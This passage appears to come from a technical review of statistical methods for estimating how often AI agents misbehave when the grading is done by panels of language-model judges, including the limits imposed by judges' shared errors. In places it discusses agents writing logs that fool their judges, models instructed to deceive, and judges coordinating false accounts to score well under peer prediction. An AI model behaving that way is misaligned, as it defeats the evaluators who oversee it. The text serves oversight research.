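The evaluator can see that judges A and B both flag 15.2% of the runs. If their labels were unrelated, they would both flag only 26% × 24%, or about 6.2%. The difference, 0.0896, is the covariance of their labels. When judges err independently, only the truth about a run connects their labels, so the covariance depends on the prevalence θ and on how strongly each judge responds to the truth. Ameur and colleagues give the formula:

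covariance of A and B = θ(1 − θ) × J_A × J_B

The covariance is 0.0768 for A and C and 0.0672 for B and C. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so the evaluator needs one more number. It comes from all three judges together. For each run, count a flag as 1 and a pass as 0, subtract each judge's average, multiply the three results, and average the products over all runs. This is the third moment, and it equals θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) × J_A × J_B × J_C, here 0.0323. The evaluator can now solve for everything:

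1. Multiply A's two covariances and divide by the remaining one: 0.0896 × 0.0768 ÷ 0.0672 = 0.1024. This equals θ(1 − θ) × J_A². The same step gives 0.0784 for B and 0.0576 for C.
2. Multiply all three covariances and take the square root, which gives 0.0215. Dividing the third moment by this cancels the Youden indices and leaves r = (1 − 2θ) ÷ √(θ(1 − θ)) = 1.5.
3. Rearranging gives θ(1 − θ) = 1 ÷ (4 + r²) = 0.16, so θ is either 0.2 or 0.8. Because r is positive, θ must be below a half, so it is 0.2.
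4. J_A is then √(0.1024 ÷ 0.16) = 0.8, and the same calculation gives 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C.

We can then calculate each judge's error rates from the share of runs it flags. Judge A's false-alarm rate is 0.26 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1, and its sensitivity is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9.

Steps 2 to 4 took positive square roots, which assumes that the judges do better than chance. The same labels would arise if 80% of the runs were bad and judge A flagged 10% of the bad runs and 90% of the clean ones, with B and C reversed in the same way. No amount of data can distinguish the two cases. Ba and colleagues, who fitted a latent class model to panels of language models, chose whichever solution agreed better with the majority vote, which similarly assumes that the majority is right more often than wrong. If the judges are worse than chance, perhaps because an agent has learned to write logs that fool them, the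 method will label bad runs clean and clean runs bad, and will estimate that the judges are accurate.

The calculation also works poorly when misconduct is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, the covariance of A and B would be only 0.0055, and its typical chance error in 1,000 runs would be about 0.0035. Because the method divides covariances by one another, errors this large would make its estimates nearly useless.

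### Why two judges are not enough

With two judges and one group of runs, five numbers are unknown: each judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence of bad runs. The judges' labels supply only three independent numbers, which are the share each judge flags and the share both flag. Judges A and B would produce the same three numbers if 30% of the runs were bad instead of 20%, with sensitivities of 75% and 67% and specificities of 95% and 94%. An evaluator with only these two judges can't tell which rate is right, however many runs the judges label.

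In their review *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) do this count for any number of judges. With three judges, there are seven unknowns and seven numbers, which is just enough information to estimate the unknowns. With four, there are nine unknowns and 15 numbers, and the evaluator can use the six spare numbers to test whether the model fits.

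If a third judge isn't available, a second group of runs can take its place. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough if both are applied to two populations with different prevalences. The second population adds only its own prevalence, bringing the unknowns to six, and each population supplies three numbers.

Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Hui and Walter could check the estimates of missed cases because other researchers had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux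 test had missed 3.0% of those patients and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates. They had no similar check on false alarms.

An evaluator could use the same design with two judges and two sets of tasks, one ordinary and one that tempts the agent to misbehave. But the method assumes that each judge's error rates are the same on both sets, and its estimates can be wrong if they differ. For example, say 10% of the ordinary runs and 40% of the tempting ones are bad, and both judges' sensitivity is 20 points lower on the tempting runs, perhaps because the agent hides its misconduct better there. If A and B have the error rates in the table on ordinary runs, the method will estimate misconduct rates of 23% and 49%. The evaluator would see no sign of a problem, because the estimated error rates are plausible and the model fits perfectly. It fits perfectly because it has six unknowns to match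 six numbers, which leaves no data to test the assumption.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Real panels often have more than three judges, more than two labels, and gaps where a judge skipped an item. Dawid and Skene (1979) published the standard method for such data in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

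The model gives each judge a table of error rates, with one row for each true category and one column for each label the judge might choose. With two categories, this is just a sensitivity and a specificity. It would be easy to estimate the tables if the true labels were known, and easy to estimate the true labels if the tables were known. The model's fitting procedure alternates between the two:

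1. Start with a guess at the true label of each item, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as the truth, and calculate the prevalence and each judge's error rates from them.
3. Use Bayes' rule with those rates to calculate a new probability for each item's true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, counting an item with a probability of 30% as three-tenths of a case.

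Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the estimates under which the observed labels are most probable.

Walter and Irwig show the effect of the extra rounds with data from three radiologists, who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining of the lungs. At least two of the radiologists reported thickening in 76 men.

| | From the majority vote | Final estimate |
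| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Cases missed by reader 1 | 14.5% | 23.5% |
| Cases missed by reader 2 | 25.0% | 35.6% |
| Cases missed by reader 3 | 15.8% | 25.1% |

The majority vote overstates the readers' accuracy because it counts a man as healthy whenever two readers miss the disease. For example, only reader 1 reported thickening in 23 of the men, so the majority vote counts all 23 as healthy. After one round of Bayes' rule, each has a probability of about 11% of having it, and with the final error rates this rises to about 27%. These men then count partly as cases that readers 2 and 3 missed.

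The final estimates are still imprecise because only about 90 of the men had the condition. The standard errors of the three miss rates are between 11 and 17 percentage points. Walter and Irwig also point out that reader 2 may look the worst only because readers 1 and 3 made the same mistakes, which would lead the model to count reader 2's correct readings as errors.

Small samples can also produce false certainty. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the alternating procedure often gives error rates of exactly zero. A flag from a judge with an estimated false-alarm rate of zero has an infinite likelihood ratio, so it would outweigh any number of passes from other judges. Their software avoids this by adding a weak prior, roughly equivalent to having already seen each judge rate eight items of every category and get 60% of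 them right. For yes-or-no labels, this prior also builds in the assumption that judges do better than chance.

### Asking one judge ten times

Asking one judge the same question repeatedly is easier than finding more judges. If the answers were independent given the truth, each repeat would work like another judge with the same error rates, and three repeats would be enough to estimate those rates.

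In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with reference answers. Each model judged 250 human-labelled items ten times under each of three versions of the instructions, giving 52,500 judgements in all.

The repeats were far from independent. A model that misjudged an item once usually misjudged it again, because the cause was something about the item. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of items with the same true label, then n repeats are worth

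n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ratings. On the easier 150 items, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten repeats were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 ratings. With ρ = 0.8, ten repeats are worth 1.22 ratings, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.25.

A latent class model that ignores this badly underestimates error rates. It treats the number of "yes" answers to each item as binomial, like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. But a consistent judge mostly gives ten "yes" answers or none, whether it is right or wrong, and the model can fit that pattern only with very low error rates. Zhang and Martinez compared the model's estimates with human labels in 42 combinations of model, instructions and difficulty. The binomial model underestimated the total error rate in all 42, and its 95% intervals for the rate of false "yes" answers never contained the true value.

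The beta-binomial model instead lets each item have its own chance of a "yes" from the judge. For items with the same true label, these chances vary around the judge's average, and one extra parameter, ρ, controls how much. The evaluator needs at least five repeats, because estimating ρ uses some of the information. On the easier items, the model's 95% intervals contained the true prevalence and the true rate of false "yes" answers about 90% of the time. They were also about 12 times as wide as the binomial model's, which shows that the repeats provided little information.

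The model worked well only when the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing):

| Judge's J | AUROC | Average error in prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.2 | 0.48 | 34 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.70 | 12 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.85 | 5 points |
| Above 0.8 | 0.96 | 3 points |

J was zero or negative in seven of the 42 combinations, all involving the harder items with the reference answer withheld. The model assumes that J is positive, so it ranked the items worse than chance in all seven. It can also be overconfident when the repeats are nearly identical. In simulations with ρ = 0.9 and ten repeats, it estimated the total error rate at about 6% on average when the true rate was 25%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 36% of the time.

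Zhang and Martinez studied one kind of task and fairly small models, and they don't claim the same correlations hold elsewhere. So an evaluator who wants to rely on repeats should measure ρ first. A small set of human labels would also show whether J is large enough.

### When the majority of an informative judge's answers is wrong

Majority voting over repeats also works only if the judge is right more than half the time on both bad runs and clean runs. Suppose a cautious judge flags 40% of bad runs and 5% of clean ones, and its repeats are independent. Its J is 0.35, so its labels carry information. But in ten repeats, it will flag a bad run six or more times only 17% of the time, so the majority vote misses most bad runs. Requiring two or more flags out of ten would catch 95% of the bad runs and falsely flag 9% of the clean ones.

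The smallest model that Zhang and Martinez tested had the opposite bias. On the easier items, it accepted 88% of correct answers and 79% of incorrect ones. A majority of its votes would accept nearly everything, although its J was slightly positive, at 0.09. A latent class model can handle both kinds of judge because it requires only a positive J, even if one error rate is above 50%. With a J this low, though, its verdicts can't be much better than chance.

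### Small sets of graded runs

The Dawid-Skene model must estimate many numbers when judges give grades. On a five-point scale, each judge's table has 25 cells, so five judges have 125. With only 50 items, most cells contain very little data.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, reduces this to 25 numbers by assuming that the grades reflect a single underlying scale of quality. Each judge has four thresholds, which mark where it moves from one grade to the next, and a parameter α, which measures how sharply its grades rise with quality. The chance that a judge gives grade k or higher is

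1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α × quality − threshold k))

The thresholds allow for harsh and lenient judges. A judge's influence on the result is roughly proportional to α², and fitting pushes α towards zero for judges whose grades don't follow the common scale.

Ahn tested AGORA on news summaries, chatbot replies and translations that people had already rated. The main panel had five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek R1. The table shows the rank correlation between the combined scores and the human ratings, for each full set and for random samples of 50 items:

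| Method | Summaries (1,600) | 50 | Replies (360) | 50 | Translations (19,725) | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple average | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 | 0.416 | 0.402 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 | 0.423 | 0.399 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AGORA was the best method in every column, though it led Dawid-Skene on summaries only in the small samples. The gains are modest. On 50 summaries, dropping the highest and lowest grades and averaging the rest scored 0.545. With 50 items, AGORA beat the simple average by at most 0.008 on 30 randomly chosen panels.

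AGORA is more useful when some judges are very bad. Ahn took panels of five or seven judges and added as many as eight more that gave random grades. On summaries, the correlation fell from 0.536 to 0.436 for the simple average and from 0.533 to 0.469 for Dawid-Skene, but stayed between 0.543 and 0.562 for AGORA. An evaluator can tell in advance whether AGORA's advantage will matter by calculating how well each judge's grades correlate with the others' and how much those correlations vary. The more they varied, the more AGORA outperformed the simple average.

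AGORA will produce wrong scores with high confidence if most of the judges agree for a bad reason. If four out of five reward long, elaborate reports, the common scale will partly measure length, and the one judge that ignores length will lose influence. The model also requires α to be positive, so it can discount a judge that gives better items lower grades, but it can't use the information in those grades. Ahn measured only how well the scores ranked the items, so the results don't show whether AGORA could estimate a rate of misconduct.

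### Peer prediction

The methods described so far need labels or grades that an evaluator can count. Peer prediction can also score written answers, such as a judge's explanation of what happened in a run. It rewards an answer for helping to predict what others say about the same question.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several participants answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant scores

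log(probability after) − log(probability before)

Suppose the expert gives judge B's account of a run a probability of 0.2. After reading judge A's account, it raises the probability to 0.5, so A scores log(0.5 ÷ 0.2) = 0.92. If A's account had been misleading and lowered the probability to 0.1, A would have scored −0.69. The participants take turns in each role, and nobody needs to know the right answer.

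The argument that this method rewards honesty rather than conformity comes from game theory. If everyone else answers honestly, and all the participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, no participant can expect to gain by lying. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result for participants with different prior beliefs. It requires large pools of participants and experts drawn from the same population, and limits on how much their beliefs differ.

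These results concern participants that try to maximise their scores, or whose training rewards high scores. Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction also works on ordinary models, all from 2024 or earlier, using about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. They instructed some participants to deceive and measured how well the scores separated these from honest ones. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of an ordinary language-model judge, the judge's scores were worse than guessing. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times as large as the expert. Qiu and colleagues argue that an expert that can't answer the question itself has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

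The researchers found the same trend with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. They also retrained a model they had taught to deceive, using scores from a tiny expert with 135 million parameters, and this recovered most of the model's lost accuracy.

The results varied much more for individual answers. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score lower, while an ordinary judge of that size reached 0.24. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy across topics also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An evaluator would therefore need some questions with known answers to choose an expert and to check whether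 the method works on the subject.

Whether peer prediction rewards honesty also depends on the other participants. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when half the participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three out of four were. The theory covers a participant who considers lying alone, not a group that coordinates its lies. If several judges give the same false account of a run, each account makes the others easier to predict, so all the judges can score well.

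## What remains when the judges share their mistakes?

Most latent class models assume conditional independence, meaning that judges' errors are unrelated once the true answer is given. Researchers can test this assumption on items with known answers, and language models violate it badly.

### How often do judges make the same mistake?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The study counted the most common label among 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such pair on average. On the 319 pairs where all nine chose the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, instead of the 0.02% that independence predicts.

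The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The formula for how much repeated ratings are worth also applies to different judges. It gives these nine the value of 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, the majority vote was right on about 94%. The Dawid-Skene model did slightly worse than the actual majority vote, at 70.7%.

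Judges can err on the same items just because those items are hard. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall. Some of the errors may also be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

Hossain and colleagues tested newer models on 400 pairs of answers, where the judge had to choose the better one:

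| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The strongest judges made few errors, but a larger share of those errors were shared. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different developers, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding the small models to the six large ones doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to and made its majority verdict slightly more accurate. The three strongest judges were still more accurate than the whole panel, so a panel whose errors are more independent isn't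 always more accurate.

Part of the correlation among strong judges' errors may come from mistakes in the reference labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong on the same item. Such labels cause a larger share of the apparent errors of better judges.

A low average correlation can also hide shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues changed some reference labels so that judges biased towards one answer position were wrong on the same items. The average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but the accuracy of its most widely supported verdicts fell to 79%.

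Most of this evidence concerns short items, but the analysis of web-browsing agents that Ameur and colleagues cite also compared judges' verdicts on runs with the same true label and similar length. If the judges were independent, the measure of dependence between them would be zero. It ranged from 0.41 to 0.70, though two of the judges used the same underlying model.

### Why do their errors coincide?

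Using judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas wrong answers picked at random would match 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, regardless of who made them. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

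Other results on model families are mixed. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Hossain and colleagues found more correlation within families on one dataset and less on another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

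Shared training data is an obvious possible cause of shared mistakes, but the evidence is indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as causes, but doesn't separate their effects. Forecasting also exaggerates the correlation, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

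The evidence is more direct for distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs, an error that the students almost never made. The teachers then graded the students' own outputs word by word. Within 42 training steps, the students' error rate rose by 13 to 23 percentage points under a training objective called forward KL, but by less than 0.05 points under another, reverse KL. Reverse KL adjusts each choice in proportion to how often the student already makes it, so a rare error becomes more frequent only slowly. Some students still acquired the error after longer training, and one kind of student acquired it quickly if it already made the error about once in a thousand outputs.

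Distillation may also explain some similarities between commercial models. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared which optional tools agents used on customer-service tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K2 matched the choices of Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more often than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 did (82.6% against 81.0%). This doesn't prove that Moonshot trained its model on Claude's outputs, and agents with similar habits don't necessarily make similar errors when they act as judges.

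Shared errors limit how accurate a vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A judge can also share errors with the agent it is judging. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

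### Why labels alone allow any prevalence

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that an evaluator cannot estimate the amount of shared error from the labels without further assumptions. If the judges' errors may depend on each other in any way, the labels are compatible with every prevalence from 0% to 100%, however many judges there are.

Let u be the pattern of labels that the whole panel gives to one run, such as "flag, flag, pass". Let p(u) be the share of all runs with that pattern, q₁(u) its share among bad runs and q₀(u) its share among clean runs. If θ is the prevalence, then

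p(u) = θ × q₁(u) + (1 − θ) × q₀(u)

The evaluator sees only p(u). Suppose that q₁ and q₀ both equal p. The right-hand side becomes θ × p(u) + (1 − θ) × p(u), which equals p(u) for any value of θ.

In this scenario, the judges may all be reacting to something unrelated to misconduct, such as the length of the log. They would often agree, but their labels would give no information about how many runs were bad. Adding a judge makes the pattern u longer but leaves the equation unchanged, and collecting more runs only makes the estimate of p(u) more precise. The three-judge calculation could give a single answer because it assumed conditional independence, which rules this scenario out whenever the judges' labels are correlated.

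It seems safe to assume that bad runs draw at least as many flags as clean ones, but this leaves the range at 0% to 100%, because q₁ and q₀ can still both equal p. Requiring strictly more flags doesn't help either, because the difference could be arbitrarily small, so the evaluator has to say how large it is.

The result also applies to confidence intervals. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that any method whose 95% intervals are valid for every possible pattern of shared error must return the full range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

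### Bounds from outside limits on the judges' errors

An evaluator who has checked the judges against a reference standard can state their minimum sensitivity and specificity. These minimums narrow the range without any assumption about how the judges' errors are related.

Each run gets a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of judges that flag it. Suppose the average score is 0.30. Earlier checks show that the average is at least 0.80 among bad runs (the panel's sensitivity) and at most 0.10 among clean runs (a specificity of at least 0.90).

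1. **Upper bound.** Bad runs contribute at least 0.80 × θ to the average score, and clean runs can't contribute less than zero. So 0.30 ≥ 0.80 × θ, and θ is at most 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 37.5%.
2. **Lower bound.** Bad runs contribute at most θ, and clean runs at most 0.10 × (1 − θ). So 0.30 ≤ θ + 0.10 × (1 − θ), and θ is at least 0.20 ÷ 0.90 = 22.2%.

In general, if the average score is w, the sensitivity is at least a and the specificity is at least b, then

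(w + b − 1) ÷ b ≤ θ ≤ w ÷ a

with negative lower bounds replaced by 0 and upper bounds above 1 replaced by 1. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give 28.6% in this example, because it treats 0.80 and 0.90 as exact values instead of minimums. For the agent whose judge flagged 80 of 1,000 runs, a sensitivity of at least 0.90 and a specificity of at least 0.95 put the rate of misconduct between 3.2% and 8.9%.

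The spread of the scores can narrow the range further. In a simulation with five labels per item, a true prevalence of 65% and both limits set at 0.70, the formula gave a range of 38.3% to 81.2%. The lower end would require 38.3% of the items to have a perfect score, but only 20.7% did. Accounting for the spread narrowed the range to between 47.9% and 78.4%.

### Why a vote count is not enough

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer applied the bounds to 1,000 chatbot responses, 65% of which were toxic according to expert review. Three older models had judged each response:

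| Judge | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bounds on prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude 2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6% to 78.9% |

These judges share mistakes. If their errors were independent, all three would have missed about 4.5% of the toxic responses and falsely flagged about 0.3% of the others. The real figures were 14.2% and 4.3%. Applying the three-judge calculation to their labels gives a prevalence of 51%, which is 14 points too low, and a sensitivity of 97% for GPT-4. The calculation treats the judges' shared misses as evidence that the responses were harmless, so it makes the judges look better than they are.

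The bounds do contain the true prevalence. It has to lie within all three judges' ranges, which puts it between 49.7% and 70.7%. That is GPT-4's own range, so the other two judges did not narrow it. Using cautious estimates of the error rates, to allow for chance in measuring them, widens the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%.

If the evaluator had stored only the number of flags on each response, the range would have been 34.8% to 73.1%, almost twice as wide. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were the only judges to flag 25% of the responses, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 were the only ones to flag another 1%. A count records two flags in both cases, although GPT-4 is far more reliable than Claude 2. It also doesn't show how many responses each judge flagged, so the evaluator has to use the panel's average error rates.

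For a larger set of 28,194 responses, only the counts had survived, and they put the prevalence between 55.4% and 100%. Evaluators should therefore keep each judge's label. If each judge answers several versions of the question, evaluators should keep every answer, since one weak judge repeating itself isn't equivalent to several good judges agreeing.

### Declaring how much dependence to allow

An evaluator can allow the judges' errors to be dependent, but only up to a set limit. Ameur and colleagues do this for three judges. If the errors were independent, the prevalence and the judges' Youden indices would determine the three covariances and the third moment exactly. The evaluator declares how far the observed values may be from these, then keeps every prevalence for which some set of Youden indices fits within the limit.

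In their example, a hidden factor influences all three judges and the true success rate is 52.5%:

| Dependence allowed | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None | 50.2% |
| Half the amount in the simulation | 45.7% to 54.7% |
| The full amount in the simulation | 41.3% to 59.7% |

The estimate that assumes independence misses the true value, while both ranges contain it. Only the wider range was guaranteed to contain it, because the narrower one allowed for less dependence than there was.

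The limit can't come from the labels being analysed, because the same labels fit many combinations of prevalence, accuracy and shared error. Ameur and colleagues accept limits from human-labelled runs, from tests that deliberately alter held-out runs, or from a range the evaluator fixed in advance. If none of these is available, they recommend reporting the independence estimate with a curve showing how the answer changes as the limit grows, and not ranking agents from these results.

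The toxicity data show how large a realistic limit can be. The covariance of GPT-4's and GPT-4 Turbo's labels was 0.164. With the same error rates and prevalence, it would have been only 0.077 if their errors had been independent, so more than half of the covariance came from shared errors. A limit of 0.09 on all four numbers would cover this, but it would allow any prevalence from about 25% to 79%. The bounds from sensitivity and specificity were much narrower. Both approaches need some human labels, and in this case it was better to use those labels to measure the judges' error rates.

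Having people check a sample of the new runs may be better still. In another simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the three-judge estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges became more dependent. The error stayed below one point when people checked a random 10% of runs.

### What disagreement can prove

Some conclusions about judges' accuracy need neither human labels nor assumptions about how errors arise. Suppose two judges label 100 runs and disagree on 30 of them. If each run has a right yes-or-no answer, exactly one judge is wrong on each of the 30. They made at least 30 errors between them, so at least one judge made 15 or more. If they agree on all 100, we can't infer how many errors they made, because both could be right every time or wrong every time. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In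 AI Safety*, bases an evaluation method on this difference between agreement and disagreement.

The method can warn an evaluator that a judge isn't accurate enough. If every judge must be at least 90% accurate, each can make at most ten errors in 100 runs, so two acceptable judges can disagree on at most 20. If two judges disagree on 30, at least one has failed the requirement, whatever the right answers are, but the disagreement doesn't show which one.

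Corrada-Emmanuel's own version uses only how often each judge gave each label. The example has 25 comparisons between two chatbot answers. GPT-4 preferred the first answer 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties. The other judge, a vote among the benchmark's creators, gave totals of 5, 10 and 10 in the same order. Suppose the right answers include eight ties. GPT-4 called only three, so it can be right on at most three of the eight and fails a requirement of 50% accuracy on every label. A program repeats this check for all 351 possible sets of totals for the right answers, and sounds the alarm if none of them allows both judges to pass.

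Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any requirement above 46% would set off the alarm, but these totals set it off only when the requirement is above two-thirds. If the right answers were 6 firsts, 15 seconds and 4 ties, both graders could be right on at least two-thirds of each label. For both to exceed two-thirds, there could be at most 5 firsts, 14 seconds and 4 ties, which accounts for only 23 of the 25 comparisons. GPT-4's accuracy on ties was about 14% when measured against human experts, so a judge can be far worse than the alarm can show.

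*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) points out that comparing judges' labels run by run reveals more than comparing their totals. If two judges each flag 30 of 100 runs, the totals are consistent with both being perfect. But if they flagged entirely different runs, they disagree on 60, so at least one made 30 or more errors.

An alarm can also test for shared errors. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) describes a three-judge estimate that assumes the judges err independently and can sometimes reveal that they don't, for example by producing an impossible result such as a negative error rate. A plausible result doesn't rule out shared errors, however. The calculation gives plausible error rates for all three toxicity judges, even though its estimate of the prevalence is far off.

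No alarm of this kind can detect when judges agree on a wrong answer. In Kohli's study, all nine judges gave the same wrong label to 29 pairs of sentences and the right label to 290 others, with no disagreement in either group. These alarms also rely on the assumption that each item has a single correct answer. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that logic can't establish this, so an alarm may sound because a judge is inaccurate or because the question has no single correct answer.

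## What if reasonable people disagree about what counts as correct?

Suppose a complete log shows that a user asked an agent to "tidy up the project folder" and that the agent deleted an old draft. Two careful people can still disagree about whether the agent exceeded its instructions, because "tidy up" may or may not include deleting things. This is called rating indeterminacy, which means that more than one rating of the same item is reasonable. Missing evidence is a different problem. If a log breaks off too early, an evaluator may never learn whether the agent deleted a file, but the question still has one right answer. Latent class models assume that each item has one hidden true label, so they treat a defensible minority view as an error.

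### Why raters disagree

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on labelling and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They argue that disagreements which look alike can need different remedies. Four of the causes they identify could all affect ratings of the deleted draft:

| Cause | Example | Would more raters help? | Would more context help? | Would clearer instructions help? |
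| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error | A rater overlooked the deletion. | Yes, if the errors are random | No | Rarely |
| Missing context | The log omits an earlier message that may have allowed deletions. | No | Yes | Only by telling raters what to assume |
| Vague instructions | The grading guide says to flag "excessive" actions but doesn't define them. | No | No | Yes |
| Differing values | Raters disagree about how much initiative an agent should take. | No | No | They can fix which view counts, but people will still disagree |

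Adding raters helps only with random errors, such as lapses of attention. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) contrasts these with systematic disagreement, which comes from unclear guidelines or raters' stable biases. Extra raters can't supply a missing fact either. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which may be hate speech, depending on who wrote it.

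An evaluator can look for random error by asking the same rater the same question some weeks later. An inattentive rater will often change the answer, while one with a settled view will usually repeat it. Few researchers do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting such a check, out of more than 80,000 in an archive of language research. The check doesn't catch a rater who has misunderstood the guide, because that rater will also repeat the same answer.

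Error may account for only a small part of the disagreement between raters. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examined why people disagreed about how neighbouring passages were connected, for example whether one described the cause of the other. It attributed 31% of the disagreement to inherent ambiguity and 11% to annotation error. The shares will differ for agents' runs, but evaluators shouldn't assume that raters in the minority are careless. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of raters, which doesn't make an unclear task any clearer.

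### What a forced choice hides

To check a judge, evaluators usually collect several human ratings of each item, treat the majority rating as correct and count how often the judge matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can select the wrong judge. The problem starts with forced choice, which makes a rater pick one answer even if two seem reasonable. The alternative is to have the rater mark every answer that could reasonably apply, which gives a response set. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, or both.

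Suppose that 40% of raters answer yes when asked whether the agent exceeded its instructions, and 60% answer no. Very different groups could produce that result:

| | Only yes is reasonable | Only no is reasonable | Both are reasonable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divided group | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Undecided group | 10% | 30% | 60% |

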